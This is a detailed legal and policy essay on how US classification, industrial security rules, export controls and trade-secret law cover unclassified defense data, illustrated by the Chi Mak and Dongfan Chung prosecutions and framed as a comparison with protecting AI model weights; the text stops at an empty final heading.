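# Unclassified export-controlled and proprietary data in defense industrial security, and what it implies for AI model weights

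## How the United States sorts and protects defense information

Defense industrial security is the body of law, contract terms and company practice that governs military information in private hands. American firms design and build most of the country's weapons, so they hold a lot of information that foreign governments want. Some of it is classified, meaning that a government official has marked it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and federal rules govern how companies store it and who may read it. The rest is unclassified but can still do harm if disclosed. Arms-export law, contract clauses, trade-secret law and the company's own locks and passwords protect it, in combinations that vary by document.

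Federal courts convicted Chi Mak in 2007 and Dongfan Chung in 2009 of crimes that involved gathering technical documents for China. Both men were engineers at defense contractors in California, and their cases largely concerned unclassified information. AI companies now face a similar question about how to protect sensitive information that is unclassified. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware and software can run the model. Private companies own the weights of most frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and these weights are generally unclassified.

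### Who may classify information

The power to classify comes mostly from presidential orders. President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set four conditions, and information must meet all of them before anyone may classify it:

1. An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision.
2. The federal government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it.
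3. It falls into one of eight categories. Weapons systems are one, and so are "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security".
4. The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to cause: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, the official must leave it unclassified.

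Original classification authority belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and government officials who have received it by written delegation. A contractor's employees never have it and can classify only derivatively. For example, an engineer who writes a new report from a Secret source marks the report Secret. A contractor that develops information it thinks should be classified must protect it as if it were classified, mark it as awaiting a determination and send it to the agency concerned. Under Obama's order, the agency has 30 days to decide.

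The second condition matters most for what follows. It appears both in the order's list of conditions and in its definition of "information", which covers only material that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Military importance alone is therefore not enough for classification. If a firm invented something of obvious value to a foreign navy, an official could classify it only if the government had one of these interests in it.

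The regulation for contractors is narrower still. Information that a company originates outside any classified contract can be classified only if it meets two conditions. It must incorporate classified information the company had already received, and the government must wholly or partly own it, control it, or have helped produce it. The exception is data on nuclear weapons and nuclear material, which a separate statute covers and which the Department of Energy may classify even when a private party generated it. A later section discusses whether model weights could meet the two ordinary conditions.

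### What the NISPOM requires of a cleared contractor

A company that needs classified information for its work comes under the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, or NISPOM. Before the program existed, an estimated 21 agencies imposed their own requirements, and the type of safe a company needed for the same item could differ from contract to contract, according to the notice that introduced the current rule, the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). In 1990 President George H. W. Bush asked for a single program. The manual's present text is a binding regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). It is newer than the Mak and Chung cases, but earlier editions were in force in the last years of both men's careers.

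A company cannot apply for a clearance itself. A government agency or a contractor already in the program must sponsor it and identify a real government need for access. The company must be organized under American law, be located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct and disclose its foreign ties. A company under too much foreign ownership, control or influence is ineligible until it takes measures to offset it. The senior manager, the security officer and the official in charge of insider threats all need personal clearances.

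A company that passes receives a facility clearance and becomes a cleared contractor. Contractors that the Department of Defense supervises also sign an agreement to follow the NISPOM and submit to inspection. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. When the department published the rule, its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversaw about 12,500 cleared entities, from one-person firms to divisions of the largest manufacturers.

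Even at a company with a facility clearance, an employee may read classified information only with a favorable government decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. An employee has a need to know when someone who already lawfully holds the information determines that the employee requires it for a task under a classified contract. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to browse Top Secret files. Companies also may not build up a reserve of cleared staff for possible future work. Non-citizens can receive at most a limited authorization for Confidential or Secret information, and only where their regular duties require it.

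A company must store classified material in a container approved by the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, or in a vault or open storage area built to federal standards. Someone must check at the end of each working day that the material and the containers are secure. The company must also run a system to deter and detect unauthorized removal, including notices at the relevant doors warning that guards may inspect what people carry. Top Secret material has further requirements, including an annual inventory, a record of each transfer, and destruction by two authorized people working together. If a company supplements its safes with alarms, a monitoring station must keep a twelve-month log of every alarm and the response to it.

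A contractor must also report promptly in writing to the FBI any "actual, probable, or possible espionage" at any of its locations. It must tell the agency that supervises it about adverse information on cleared employees, suspicious contacts, changes in ownership, and any loss or suspected compromise of classified material. Among other duties, cleared employees must report foreign contacts and usually get approval before private foreign travel.

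The insider-threat program is meant to connect these scattered facts. Storage rules do little to stop an employee who has the combination to the safe, so each contractor must appoint a senior official to gather, combine and report information that may point to an employee misusing authorized access. During an official investigation, the company must hand over relevant personnel, security and computer-security records on request.

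Finally, the supervising agency conducts recurring reviews of the company, sometimes unannounced, which can extend to "all areas and receptacles" under the company's control. The company also inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies the result in writing. A company that cannot or will not protect classified information can lose its clearance and therefore its classified work.

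Requirements like these, which we can call *safeguarding rules*, set in advance how a holder must store information, who may see it and who checks compliance. A contractor can break one even if no spy goes near the document.

The NISPOM's safeguards protect classified information, but some of its reporting duties apply more broadly. The duty to tell the FBI about possible espionage has no exception for unclassified documents, and cleared employees have reporting duties whether or not they are working with classified material. The requirements for safes, inventories and need-to-know decisions apply only to classified material. In a cleared factory, the employees around an unclassified drawing are therefore monitored, but the NISPOM does not require them to lock the drawing up.

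### Export law and the other unclassified categories

Export law consists mostly of *transfer rules*, which forbid passing information to certain people or places and penalize violations. They let the holder decide how to guard the information.

The United States divides export controls between two sets of regulations, as the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) explains. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military items on the United States Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover nearly everything else and include a control list of items with both civilian and military uses. An item subject to the EAR may not need a license, because the requirement depends on why the item is controlled and where it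 is going.

The ITAR apply to technical data as well as hardware. The first part of the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data* covers information, other than software, that is necessary to design, develop or produce a defense article. The NISPOM's parallel definition extends to operation, repair and modification, and mentions blueprints, drawings, photographs and instructions. Sending such material abroad generally requires a license. Information in the public domain ordinarily falls outside the controls, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (1993). The EAR's counterpart to technical data is "technology".

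Information does not have to be classified or government-owned for these controls to apply. In *Government's Notice of Motion and Motion in Limine*, the federal prosecutors in Mak's case, Cardona, Staples and Missakian (2007), told the judge that the arms-export rules and the classification system are separate, so an unclassified document may be export-restricted, and a classified one remains restricted even if the ITAR do not cover it.

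Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national within the United States also counts as an export to that person's own country. The University of Northern Iowa's *Export Controls*, a guide for researchers, calls this a *deemed export*, and the University of Montana uses the same term for disclosures of technical data under the ITAR. A conversation in a laboratory can therefore require a license. Permanent residents generally count as U.S. persons, so the rule does not cover every employee born abroad.

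Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy subjects to protective handling. The definition expressly excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems and that has no such connection to an executive agency. CUI rules also concern safeguarding, but they are separate from the NISPOM's, and the Code of Federal Regulations places CUI compliance "outside the scope" of the industrial security program. Inspectors may assess it during a NISPOM review only if the company needs classified access, its classified contract has CUI provisions and it has already received the criteria they will use. The protections a contractor must have in place are discussed with the 2018 breach of a Navy contractor.

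Naval nuclear propulsion information covers the design, manufacture, operation and repair of the power plants in nuclear-powered ships. It can be classified or unclassified. As Cardona and colleagues told the court, the Navy's reactor program can mark even unclassified documents "NOFORN", for "Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals". Readers may well mistake these unclassified documents for classified ones.

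The last category is purely proprietary data, which a company keeps to itself because competitors would profit from it. This information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has economic value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. (The meaning of "reasonable measures" mattered in Chung's case.) Trade-secret law doesn't impose inspections or specific safeguards, but it gives owners a reason to protect their information, because those who take no measures may be unable to claim a trade secret.

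### Whether export law contains a storage duty

The distinction between safeguarding rules and transfer rules would be of little use if the ITAR or the EAR specified how companies must store technical data. The most likely source of such a requirement is an encryption provision that the State Department added in the 2019 rule, because it mentions storage and sets a technical standard.

The Code of Federal Regulations' list *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* allows a company to send, take or store unclassified technical data abroad without a license if it encrypts the data end to end, to a federal standard or an equivalent of at least 128-bit strength. No third party may have the means to decrypt the data. The company also must not intentionally send the data to someone in a proscribed country, such as China, or store it there. The Commerce Department's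 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a matching provision for unclassified technology and software in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

This exemption is optional. During drafting, one commenter asked for a transition period so exporters could upgrade their computer systems. The Department of State refused because nothing in the paragraph "places any new requirements on exporters". A firm that keeps its technical data unencrypted on a server in Ohio, where only U.S. persons can reach it, has not exported the data. The same list excludes any transfer of technical data from a person in the United States to a U.S. person in the United States.

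That reply concerned one paragraph, so it doesn't establish what the rest of the regulations contain. The structure of the whole scheme is better evidence. The ITAR require a license for what the department calls a "controlled event", such as an export. For encrypted data, the event occurs when someone releases the data. Storing data in the United States where only Americans have access to it is not a controlled event. The ITAR do impose standing duties on manufacturers, such as registration and record-keeping, and an individual license can carry security conditions, but neither is a general rule on how to secure technical drawings.

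In practice, the rules are less lax than this may sound. A company with foreign employees must either obtain licenses or keep technical data away from them, which it can hardly do without passwords and access lists. *Access Information* (2022), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines "access information" to include decryption keys, network access codes and passwords, and using one to release encrypted technical data to a foreign person is an export. Several commenters asked the department to excuse cloud customers whose provider had promised by contract not to store data in a forbidden country. The department declined and said it would review possible violations case by case. A careless company therefore runs a legal risk, but no official checks its security beforehand, and it learns whether it complied only after the data has gone somewhere.

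### One drawing under several labels

A hypothetical cleared contractor in Ohio makes an actuator, the part that moves a missile's fins. The firm developed the actuator with its own money and does not share its tolerances with competitors. Later the Air Force pays the firm to adapt the actuator to a new missile, and an engineer produces a revised drawing. No official has classified the drawing, but the Munitions List covers the part, so the drawing is technical data under the ITAR. The table compares the rules that apply to the drawing under the ITAR alone with those that would apply if it were Secret.

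| What happens to the drawing | If it were Secret | Unclassified, under the ITAR alone |
|---|---|---|
| It lies overnight in an unlocked desk | Breach of the storage rules | No export |
| An American engineer takes it home without permission | Security violation, which the firm must look into | No export, though it may be evidence of an attempt |
| The engineer shows it to a foreign colleague at the next desk | Unauthorized disclosure, unless the colleague has limited access and a need to know | Deemed export, which needs a license |
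| The firm keeps an encrypted copy on a server in Germany | Forbidden without government authorization | No export, if the encryption meets the standard |
| The engineer emails it to a buyer in China | Illegal | Illegal |

The two columns match only in the last row, where the drawing is already within a foreign government's reach. The first two rows describe how a long theft by an insider might begin, and in those rows the employer has no ITAR rule to enforce.

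Other categories add some of the protection that export law lacks. The engineer made the revised drawing for the Air Force, and export law restricts its circulation, so it also fits the definition of CUI. The firm must then protect it as its contract requires for CUI, and keeping it in an unlocked desk may be a breach after all. The drawing is also proprietary to the extent that it contains the firm's secret tolerances. An employee who hands it to an American competitor across the street may well have stolen a trade secret, even though nothing was exported. Because the firm is cleared, it must also report to the FBI in writing if it learns of possible espionage, even if the case involves this drawing, which does not have to be kept in a safe.

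The firm's original drawing, from before the Air Force was involved, has less protection. It shows much the same part, and a foreign missile designer might find it just as useful. But the firm produced it for itself, with no agency's money or information, and keeps it in its own systems, so it is not CUI. Ordinarily an official could not classify it either, since the government does not own or control it and nobody produced it for the government. Both sets of safeguarding rules depend on a connection to the government, which this drawing lacks, so the firm decides how well to guard it. The ITAR still apply, because they depend on what the drawing describes. The firm may not send the drawing to China or show it to a foreign visitor without a license. If the firm took reasonable care to protect the drawing, it can also sue an employee who steals it.

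## Chi Mak and unclassified naval technology

Chi Mak was a senior electrical engineer at Power Paragon, a contractor in Anaheim, California, that designed and built electrical systems for Navy ships and submarines. On October 28, 2005, federal agents stopped his brother, Tai Mak, and his sister-in-law at Los Angeles International Airport before they boarded a flight to China. Their luggage held a disc with encrypted copies of technical papers that Chi Mak had given his brother. Agents arrested Chi Mak the same night, and a jury later convicted him of trying to export two of the papers, both of which were unclassified.

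The FBI had been watching Mak for about 18 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Once-hyped Chinese 'spy' case goes to the jury* reported that anonymous officials in early press accounts had compared the possible damage to that done by John Walker, who gave Navy codes to the Soviet Union for 17 years. Prosecutors never charged Mak with espionage and relied mainly on export law instead. The Washington Times (2007) reported as the trial opened that they had backed off spy charges because searches had turned up mostly unclassified information.

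### The three documents

The export charges concerned three documents. One was a paper on the Navy's Quiet Electric Drive (QED), a project to make ships and submarines harder to hear. Mak was the project's lead engineer at Power Paragon, according to an FBI affidavit described in the Los Angeles Times' *Four Accused of Stealing U.S. Secrets* (2005). The paper discussed an inverter, a device that smooths the wave of current driving an electric motor so that the motor runs more quietly. Prosecutors wrote in a filing quoted by The Washington Times (2008) that the paper also discussed a particular method of powering a submarine. When the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided Mak's appeal in *USA v. Chi Mak*, Judge Smith (2012) noted that noise is a submarine's greatest vulnerability.

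Another paper covered solid-state power switches, which protect a ship's electrical equipment and transfer it between power sources. The third document was a proposal for "zonal power" on the DD(X), a planned destroyer.

The DD(X) proposal was not among the files on the disc that prosecutors charged Mak with trying to export. The *Second Superseding Indictment*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, alleged that Mak had given the proposal to his brother by February 2004 and exported it the next month. The judge dismissed that count before the jury began deliberating, so the jury never decided whether Mak had exported the proposal. The Washington Times (2007) reported that prosecutors said Tai Mak was the courier and would face those charges himself.

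In their motion of March 5, 2007, Cardona and colleagues told the judge that the "vast majority" of the information in the case was unclassified naval nuclear propulsion information. They put all three documents in this category, but added in a footnote that at least one should have been classified.

The prosecutor made the assertion in the footnote while arguing that classification was irrelevant, and didn't name the document or explain who had failed to classify it. No official with classification authority had signed the footnote. Still, the government could probably have classified at least the QED paper if an official had judged its disclosure damaging enough. The paper came out of a Navy project, so the government likely had the interest in it that classification requires.

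One trial report suggests that officials classified the documents after the arrest. A Navy investigator acknowledged on the stand that they "were not classified until the summer of 2006", according to Fox News (2015). This conflicts with a March 2007 motion in which prosecutors still called the documents unclassified. The investigator or the reporter may have confused classification with the State Department's export certification, which came at about that time.

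### Why exporting them was still a crime

The Munitions List names types of equipment rather than individual documents. Category VI covers warships, naval nuclear propulsion plants, their specially designed parts, and technical data directly related to any of these. The State Department certified that all three documents contained such data.

The State Department certified the switch and QED papers as export-controlled about eight and eleven months after Mak's arrest. Mak argued on appeal that the government had therefore punished him for something that was legal when he did it. Smith rejected the argument, reasoning that the papers had always fallen within Category VI because they related to warships, and that the certification only confirmed this. He added that the government could hardly keep a current list of every qualifying document. Engineers therefore have to judge for themselves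 whether a paper falls into a listed category, and they may not get an official determination until after an arrest.

A defendant has little room to dispute that answer. The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR, bars courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defense article. Cardona and colleagues argued that the bar also covers the decision that a particular document fits a category. They cited *United States v. Spawr Optical Research*, a case about laser mirrors exported to the Soviet Union. In that case, the Ninth Circuit said that trial courts must accept a similar decision under commercial export law "right or wrong".

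Two officials from L-3 Communications, Power Paragon's parent company, testified that the switch paper contained nothing sensitive and that releasing it to China posed no threat, the Los Angeles Times reported. Mak conceded that the court could not review the certification, so their testimony could not take the paper off the Munitions List. The judge told jurors to accept that both papers contained information required to design, make or operate defense articles, regardless of what any witness had said.

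The ITAR's license requirement amounted to a ban in this case, because the State Department would not license exports of technical data to China under an arms embargo. President George H. W. Bush had suspended arms exports to China in June 1989, after the Chinese government responded violently to the Tiananmen Square protests, and Congress wrote the suspension into law the following February.

The government also had to prove that Mak acted willfully, meaning that he intended to violate a legal duty he knew about. It did not have to show that he had read the regulations. On appeal, Smith found "overwhelming evidence," including Mak's extensive training in export compliance, that Mak knew his actions were illegal.

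Prosecutors worried that jurors would take "unclassified" to mean "free to share". When the charges came out, Mak's lawyer had said that his client's field was "not classified" and "not even prohibited from distribution". Export Law Blog replied that being unclassified was no defense under export law. Cardona and the other prosecutors called the classification issue a "red herring" and asked the judge to exclude any evidence or argument about it. The judge never ruled on the motion, and witnesses discussed the papers' classification status at trial.

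### Whether the papers were already public

Mak's main defense was that the information was in the public domain and therefore outside the ITAR. Under those rules, information can enter the public domain through libraries, patents or unlimited distribution at a U.S. conference open to the public.

Mak had some good evidence that the material was already public. He had presented the QED paper at a 2004 meeting of the American Society of Naval Engineers, which distributed it to attendees afterward, and a co-author had presented it in Scotland the year before. Mak and his colleagues had also presented the switch paper at a symposium a few months before the arrest. Defense witnesses testified that anyone could buy some of the materials from the society's website until the government stopped the sales, months after the arrest. Mak testified that he was sending conference handouts to two academics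 in Hong Kong and a family friend on the mainland, according to The New York Sun's *Accused Chinese Spy Testifies in His Own Defense*.

Prosecutors described the family friend as Mak's handler. They also had "tasking lists" from China with requests for specific military technology. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008), the lists included instructions for Mak to take part in seminars and compile what he learned onto discs. So even if the papers did come from conferences, Mak could have been collecting them for the Chinese government.

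In their motion, the prosecutors argued much more broadly that the public-domain exception did not apply to China at all. The ITAR's "exemptions" are not available for exports to embargoed countries, and Cardona and colleagues treated the exception as one of these. If they were right, mailing a library book on submarines to Beijing could be a crime.

Clif Burns, an export lawyer who advised the defense, answered in Export Law Blog's *Prosecution Run A-Mak* (2007). He wrote that an exemption removes the need for a license for technical data, but public information is not technical data at all. The same part of the definition of technical data excludes scientific principles commonly taught in universities. Burns argued that, by the prosecutors' logic, American universities could be prosecuted for teaching those principles to Chinese graduate students.

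The jury never had to choose between these readings. Burns later wrote in Export Law Blog's *Here We Go Again* (2008) that prosecutors had agreed to an instruction that public-domain information was outside the ITAR. The judge told jurors that the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the information in each paper was not in the public domain. But he also said that a paper was exempt from control only if *all* of its information was public. An author who had published most of a paper could therefore still be convicted over the rest.

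On appeal, Mak argued that the trial judge had effectively taken the public-domain question away from the jury by telling it to accept that the papers contained information required for defense articles. Smith disagreed because technical data must also not be public, and the judge had left that question to the jury. In his closing argument, one prosecutor had failed to separate the two requirements, telling jurors that the court had already said the QED paper "is technical data". Smith wrote that the remark appeared objectionable and inaccurate out of context, but found that the instructions had still left the jury free to consider Mak's defense.

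He also rejected a free-speech challenge. The export rules restrict information because of its military function, regardless of the viewpoint it expresses, and they do not restrict published scholarship. The jury instructions contradict some readers' interpretation of the verdict, that even public information needs a license to be sent to China.

Jurors do not give reasons, so it is unclear why they rejected the defense. Burns suggested that they may have decided the naval engineers' conference did not meet the rule's requirement of being "generally accessible to the public". Prosecutors stressed that the most relevant patent did not disclose the information in the QED paper.

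The two sides also disputed whether Power Paragon had approved the presentations. Its head of security, Fred Witham, testified that it had not, and that the company would have needed the State Department's permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accused spy's defense bolstered by e-mails*. The defense produced 2004 emails in which Mak told his supervisor and the company's president that he planned to attend a symposium.

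In May 2007 the jury convicted Mak of conspiracy to violate export law, two counts of attempted export, acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and making false statements to investigators. In March 2008 the judge sentenced him to 293 months in prison, or almost 24 and a half years, and fined him $50,000. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2012. Only the conspiracy and attempt convictions depended on whether the information was export-controlled.

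It is hard to say how much damage the disc would have done, because there was evidence that the papers had already circulated. No witness at trial said that Mak had given information to China, but a Navy investigator testified that Mak had confessed to giving it information for two decades. The interview was not recorded, and Mak denied confessing.

### Mak's clearance and the rules for handling the papers

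Mak apparently held a Secret clearance, the level given in OC Weekly's *The Boring Identity*, which drew on the court files and reported that he had access to more than 200 Navy projects. The indictment states that his job gave him access to classified information but does not specify a clearance level. According to The New York Sun's *Prosecution Challenges Credibility of Accused Spy*, Mak testified that he had never wanted to handle classified work and had applied for a clearance because a supervisor thought it would help the company. He admitted leaving some relatives off the application.

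The government had therefore vetted Mak before he could see classified material, although it relied on incomplete answers. The main visible control on unclassified propulsion information was the NOFORN marking, which barred foreigners from seeing it. When interviewed on the night of his arrest, Mak acknowledged that the QED paper was marked NOFORN, but pointed out that many non-citizens attended conferences where engineers discussed the same system.

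The Department of Justice said in its announcement that some of the information Mak collected was also subject to restrictions on "distribution, storage and handling", but did not specify them. Witham testified that Power Paragon's own rules strictly forbade employees to take documents home and that the company kept its records in a secure location.

Employees do not seem to have followed the policy closely. Three Power Paragon engineers said earlier in the case that taking NOFORN documents home was common, and Witham told the court he hadn't known this. Mak said he was unaware of any such ban and that his boss had encouraged employees to work at home. Agents found more than 1,000 pages marked NOFORN in his house, OC Weekly reported. Prosecutors told the jury that taking them home was illegal, but the indictment did not charge it as a separate crime.

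The New York Sun reported that none of the documents at Mak's house were marked classified. Prosecutors said he had copied classified documents from the company's safe but had kept those copies in his office cubicle.

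## Dongfan Chung and proprietary aerospace documents

The investigation of Mak led the FBI to Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer whose contact details were in Mak's address books. When agents searched Mak's home again in June 2006, they found a 1987 letter to Chung from Gu Weihao, an official in China's aviation ministry. Gu thanked Chung for earlier information, asked for more about airliners and the space shuttle, and recommended Mak as a safe channel for sending it.

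Agents searched Chung's trash and found Boeing papers hidden between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. On September 11, 2006, they searched his house with his consent. Judge Susan Graber wrote in *United States v. Chung* (2011), the Ninth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, that they found about 300,000 pages of Boeing and Rockwell documents. Roughly 250,000 of those pages were in binders in an unfinished storage area under the house.

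Chung was born in China in 1936 and became an American citizen in 1972. He spent most of his career at Rockwell International and then at Boeing, which bought Rockwell's space division in 1996. He mainly analyzed stresses on the forward fuselage of the space shuttle. Boeing laid him off in September 2002, but he returned as a contractor in 2003 to help study the crash of the shuttle *Columbia* and stayed until the search.

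Prosecutors charged Chung mainly under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which punishes people who steal trade secrets, or knowingly possess stolen ones, to benefit a foreign government. It was the first case under the act to go to trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese-born engineer convicted of espionage*. Chung waived a jury, so Cormac Carney, the judge who had sentenced Mak, decided the case himself. In *United States v. Chung*, Carney (2009) found him guilty of conspiracy, six counts of economic espionage, acting as an unregistered agent of China and lying to the FBI. He acquitted Chung of obstructing justice.

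### Six documents out of 300,000 pages

Each economic-espionage count rested on a single document. Four of these documents concerned an antenna for the space shuttle, and two concerned launch equipment for the Delta IV rocket. The other documents included papers on the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the Chinook helicopter, many of them proprietary or export-controlled. Prosecutors used this material as evidence of what Chung was doing but did not charge it as trade secrets. They did not allege trade secrets even in the 700 or more shuttle specifications he had taken from a restricted Boeing database.

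The statute of limitations also required the charges to rest on conduct from February 6, 2003 onward, but the best evidence that Chung had sent material to China was much older. In 1985 he visited an aircraft factory in Nanchang, received a list of more than 45 technical questions and later sent answers to some of them. He also supplied 24 manuals on the B-1 bomber. Rockwell had prohibited sharing the manuals outside the company and selected federal agencies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Convicted of Economic Espionage* (2009).

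The evidence was less direct for the relevant years. Chung downloaded more shuttle specifications in the fall of 2003, indexed them on his home computer and flew to China that December, but Graber found no direct evidence of what he did there. Prosecutors could still win because the act covers possession. They had to prove that he knowingly possessed stolen trade secrets during those years and intended to benefit China, but not that he delivered anything.

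Chung told agents that he had planned to write a book. His lawyer called him a "pack rat" and showed Judge Carney photographs of a house so cluttered that papers filled the bathtub, according to the Associated Press' *Engineer tried in spying case*. Carney called the pack-rat explanation "ludicrous", and the appeals court held that a reasonable judge could also reject Chung's claim about the book, given his history. How much his collecting helped China is uncertain. John Pike, who directed the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did it take so long to catch spy for China?* that he could not detect any Chinese military advances beyond what he would have expected.

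Export law was important in the case against Mak but played almost no part in this verdict. A State Department official certified that the six papers contained export-controlled technical data, much as the department had done in Mak's case. On appeal, the government conceded that Carney had violated Chung's right to confront the witnesses against him by admitting the certificate. The Ninth Circuit found the error harmless because economic espionage does not require proof that a document is export-controlled.

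### The trade-secret test and the antenna papers

The Ninth Circuit read the definition of a trade secret as requiring the government to prove three things: that the information was actually secret, that its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that it had independent economic value because it was secret. Information is not secret if the public already knows it or can readily learn it by proper means.

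Chung did not dispute on appeal that the Delta IV papers passed this test, so the argument was about the antenna documents. In the 1990s NASA considered replacing the shuttle's dish antenna with a phased array, an antenna made of many small elements that fits into the spacecraft's skin. Boeing's engineers had to work out how to mount it on the fuselage and remove its heat. Two of the four antenna documents listed the tasks and hours this would take. The other two were slide presentations that gave the planned number of elements. NASA never installed the antenna.

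Boeing had not made the lists public. The slides were less clearly secret, because Boeing engineers had presented similar material at a NASA-sponsored conference that competitors attended. But the engineers had not disclosed the number of elements, so the court still considered the slides secret. Mak's jury had heard a similar rule under export law, that publishing most of a paper did not exempt the rest from control.

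The court relied on testimony from Emad Farag, a Boeing engineer, to find that the papers had economic value. He said the lists would show competitors how Boeing worked and what it spent on each type of task, which could help them underbid the company. A competitor could also tell from the number of elements that the antenna did not need an active cooling system, and that number affected the cost of development. Boeing was the only contractor for fitting the antenna to the shuttle, but other firms could compete to build it. The papers met the requirement because they could help a business rival, and the government did not have to prove that they had any military use.

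Boeing kept none of the four documents under lock and key, and only the slide presentations had proprietary markings. The court relied instead on measures that covered the whole plant. Guards checked identification at the entrance, and Boeing reserved the right to search employees' belongings and cars. It trained employees not to share documents with outsiders and had them sign confidentiality agreements, as Chung did. Carney added that engineers could see the documents only if they needed them and had a manager's approval.

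Companies can fail this part of the test. The Ninth Circuit cited an earlier ruling that a company's job manuals were not trade secrets, because employees could take them home and nobody had told them that the manuals were secret or how to protect them. Boeing was stricter. Several of its engineers testified that they could take papers home temporarily but not permanently.

Boeing's security measures were reasonable enough to support Chung's conviction, even though they had not stopped him from filling the space under his house with company documents. Courts consider what the owner did to protect the information, even if it failed. If a theft proved that the owner's security was unreasonable, no one could ever be convicted of stealing trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit later took the same approach to a theft from the chemical company DuPont, according to the law firm Dechert's *Ninth Circuit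 Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage*. The government had to prove that DuPont took reasonable measures, but not that no disclosures had occurred.

A conviction like Chung's is therefore weak evidence that a company's security is adequate against a foreign government. A confidentiality agreement gives a company grounds to sue an employee who leaves for a competitor, but it does little to stop someone who is already willing to risk prison.

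The measures did help convict Chung in another way, by making it clear to him that Boeing considered its documents secret. Prosecutors argued that they did not need to prove he knew the papers contained trade secrets. Carney ruled that they did, but he thought the burden would be light, because an employee can see whether a plant has guards, whether a document has a proprietary stamp and whether the company lets people take papers home. Chung had also used correction fluid on more than a third of the specifications he downloaded in 2002, covering details such as user names and dates. On one he covered a warning that the contents were proprietary.

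Boeing guarded the two Delta IV papers more closely. They described a system that swings a fuel mast and its hoses clear of the rocket in less than a second. A large team spent five years developing it, and the work cost Boeing close to $50 million. Employees had to lock up paper copies at night and could not take them out of the building, but Chung had them at home. Scientific American's *Former Boeing engineer convicted of handing over trade secrets on the shuttle* reported that, according to the indictment, he had never worked on the Delta IV.

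### A national-defense sentence for unclassified papers

In February 2010 Carney sentenced Chung, then 73, to 188 months in prison, or nearly 16 years. Federal sentencing guidelines give each crime an offense level, with longer recommended sentences for higher levels. No guideline covers acting as an unregistered foreign agent, so the judge had to use the one for the most similar crime.

The defense proposed the economic espionage guideline, which starts at offense level 6 and rises with the financial loss. Carney rejected it because he saw no accurate way to measure the financial loss from acting as a foreign agent. He said at sentencing that he could not "put a price tag" on national security, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2010). He instead chose the guideline for "Gathering National Defense Information," which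 starts at level 35 for Top Secret information and at level 30 otherwise.

Chung argued that this guideline applies only to classified information, and he had none. He has some support in a background note to the guidelines, under which offense levels in this area generally depend on how the government has classified the information, according to the text in Justia's *Criminal Law*. The Ninth Circuit replied that the guideline has only two categories, so everything that is not Top Secret falls into the lower one, classified or not.

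The government also did not have to hold the information. The court relied on earlier espionage cases, including the Supreme Court's 1941 decision in *Gorin*. Under these cases, the information must relate to national defense and be nonpublic to some degree, and the person must intend to help a foreign nation or injure the United States. A case involving papers kept at a contractor's plant can meet all of these requirements.

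The Espionage Act covers information "relating to the national defense" and does not mention classification. *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info* (Secrecy News, 2011) explained that courts had also required the government to hold the information closely, which in practice almost always meant classified government information. In an October 2011 petition for rehearing, Chung's appellate lawyer, John Cline, wrote that the Ninth Circuit was the first court in any reported case to extend "national defense information" to unclassified material that a private organization had produced and held.

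Cline said that every earlier decision applying the guideline had involved classified information. One dispute over the guideline concerned Michael Ray Aquino, who, according to the Third Circuit, had pleaded guilty to keeping two documents he knew were classified. Cline warned that prosecutors could now use the Espionage Act itself against people outside government who disclosed, or merely possessed, unclassified company documents. He argued that any such expansion of the law should come from Congress and the Sentencing Commission.

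Cline also disputed the court's statement that Chung "gathered and gave" Chinese officials nonpublic information on several programs, including the Delta IV. He said there was no evidence that Chung had transmitted any secret material. Cline seems to have been right about the Delta IV. In her own account of the evidence, Graber described Chung possessing the rocket papers but did not describe him delivering them.

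His warning about the Espionage Act is harder to assess. The court was only looking for the closest guideline to a different crime, and it said it was applying this one by analogy. How broadly courts should read "national defense information" also remained in dispute. In a 2013 filing in another case, the U.S. government contrasted the Supreme Court's broad reading in *Gorin* with the Fourth Circuit's narrower one. Still, the Ninth Circuit had reasoned from Espionage Act cases, so a prosecutor seeking to stretch the act could cite its opinion. The court denied a rehearing on December 16, according to an update from FAS, the newsletter's publisher.

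Trade-secret theft can bring a much shorter sentence than Chung's. Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at another Southern California company, received 46 months for stealing technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade missiles, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. The guideline doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two cases differ in many other ways.

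### If the papers had been classified

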